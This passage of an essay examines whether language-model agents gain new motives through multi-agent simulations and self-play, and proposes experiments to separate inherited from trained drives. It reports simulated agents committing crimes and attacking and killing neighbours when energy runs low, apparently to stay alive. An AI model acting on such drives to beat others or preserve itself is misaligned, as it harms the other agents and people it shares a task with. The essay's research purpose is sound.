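Fortune (2026) quotes the simulation's creators as saying that, over long periods, agents stop following rules mechanically and begin to explore their limits. But time doesn't seem to be the main factor, since Grok's world collapsed in four days, while Claude's agents went 15 days without a recorded crime.

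The company's evidence is limited because it reports only one representative run per world, though it says other runs followed the same general pattern with different numbers. It also found that a model's agents behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of themselves. Earlier training therefore shapes how a model responds to its circumstances, including the other agents, rather than fixing one way of behaving.

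### Self-play for language models

None of these simulations changed the models' weights. Training by self-play does change them, so it could in principle give a language model a new motive.

*SPIRAL* (2025) describes training language models on two-player zero-sum games. Self-play created an autocurriculum that kept improving the model, whereas training against a fixed opponent failed. The skills also carried over to reasoning tests in several different models.

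In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both sets and solves problems about computer programs. It looks at a few earlier problems and proposes a new program with an input. A computer runs the program, checks that it is safe and gives the same output every time, and records that output. Valid problems join the pool from which the model draws its next examples. The model's two roles take the place of two players, and the tasks change as the model does, although the roles do not compete.

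Training a model to win such games might only improve its reasoning, or it might also make the model prefer that others lose. Higher scores on reasoning tests can't show which has happened, because a model with that preference can solve the same equations as a model without it.

A simple choice could show whether a model has only learned to earn points or has acquired a drive to beat opponents. The model can give both players 5 points, or take 4 for itself and leave the other player 1. The experimenter tells it that nobody wins and that only its own points count. A model that has only learned to earn points should choose 5 each, while one with a drive to beat opponents might give up a point to finish three ahead. The experimenter would need to repeat the choice in unfamiliar settings, such as dividing work or prizes, because a model might also pick the unequal split out of habit whenever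 a task looks like a game.

### Separating inherited motives from new ones

Suppose a model takes the unequal split in 45% of cases after self-play. That figure means little without a measurement from before self-play, when the rate might already have been 20%. Even the 25-point increase could come from further training of any kind, so a second copy of the model could get an equal amount of training on puzzles without an opponent. If that copy's rate rose to 30%, self-play would account for the remaining 15 points. The experimenter should also measure the rate during training, because comparing only the first and last versions would miss a temporary rise like the one Alparslan and colleagues found.

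Base models, which have only learned to predict text, can help trace where a motive came from. If a base model already attacks its neighbour when energy runs out, the motive probably came from human writing. If only the finished assistant does so, later training is the more likely cause. However, a base model has no settled character. It takes on whatever character suits the opening text, such as a soldier in a war story, so the experimenter would have to average results over many different openings.

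Varying the prompt can show how far a motive depends on wording. Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack" and got comparable results, but their prompt still included the statement that agents would die. A stronger test would keep every rule but remove the language of life and death. Energy would become a counter, an agent whose counter ran out would leave the grid, and the prompt would contain no questions about feelings. If GPT-4o stopped attacking, the original language probably caused the attacks. If it continued, it might be protecting its place on the grid or just collecting points.

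The opposite change would keep the prompt's references to hunger and death but let agents that die return at once with full energy. Agents would first have several rounds to learn this. An agent that kept killing its neighbours would be following the story in the prompt or an inherited drive. To tell these apart, the experimenter could remove the attack command and see whether the agent found another way to stay alive.

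Even a careful comparison of a model before and after self-play may not show whether it has acquired a new drive. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, and a base model probably contains a character that would rather win than do well. Self-play might bring this character out in half of all games instead of one in a thousand, which would make an existing disposition dominant rather than create a new one.
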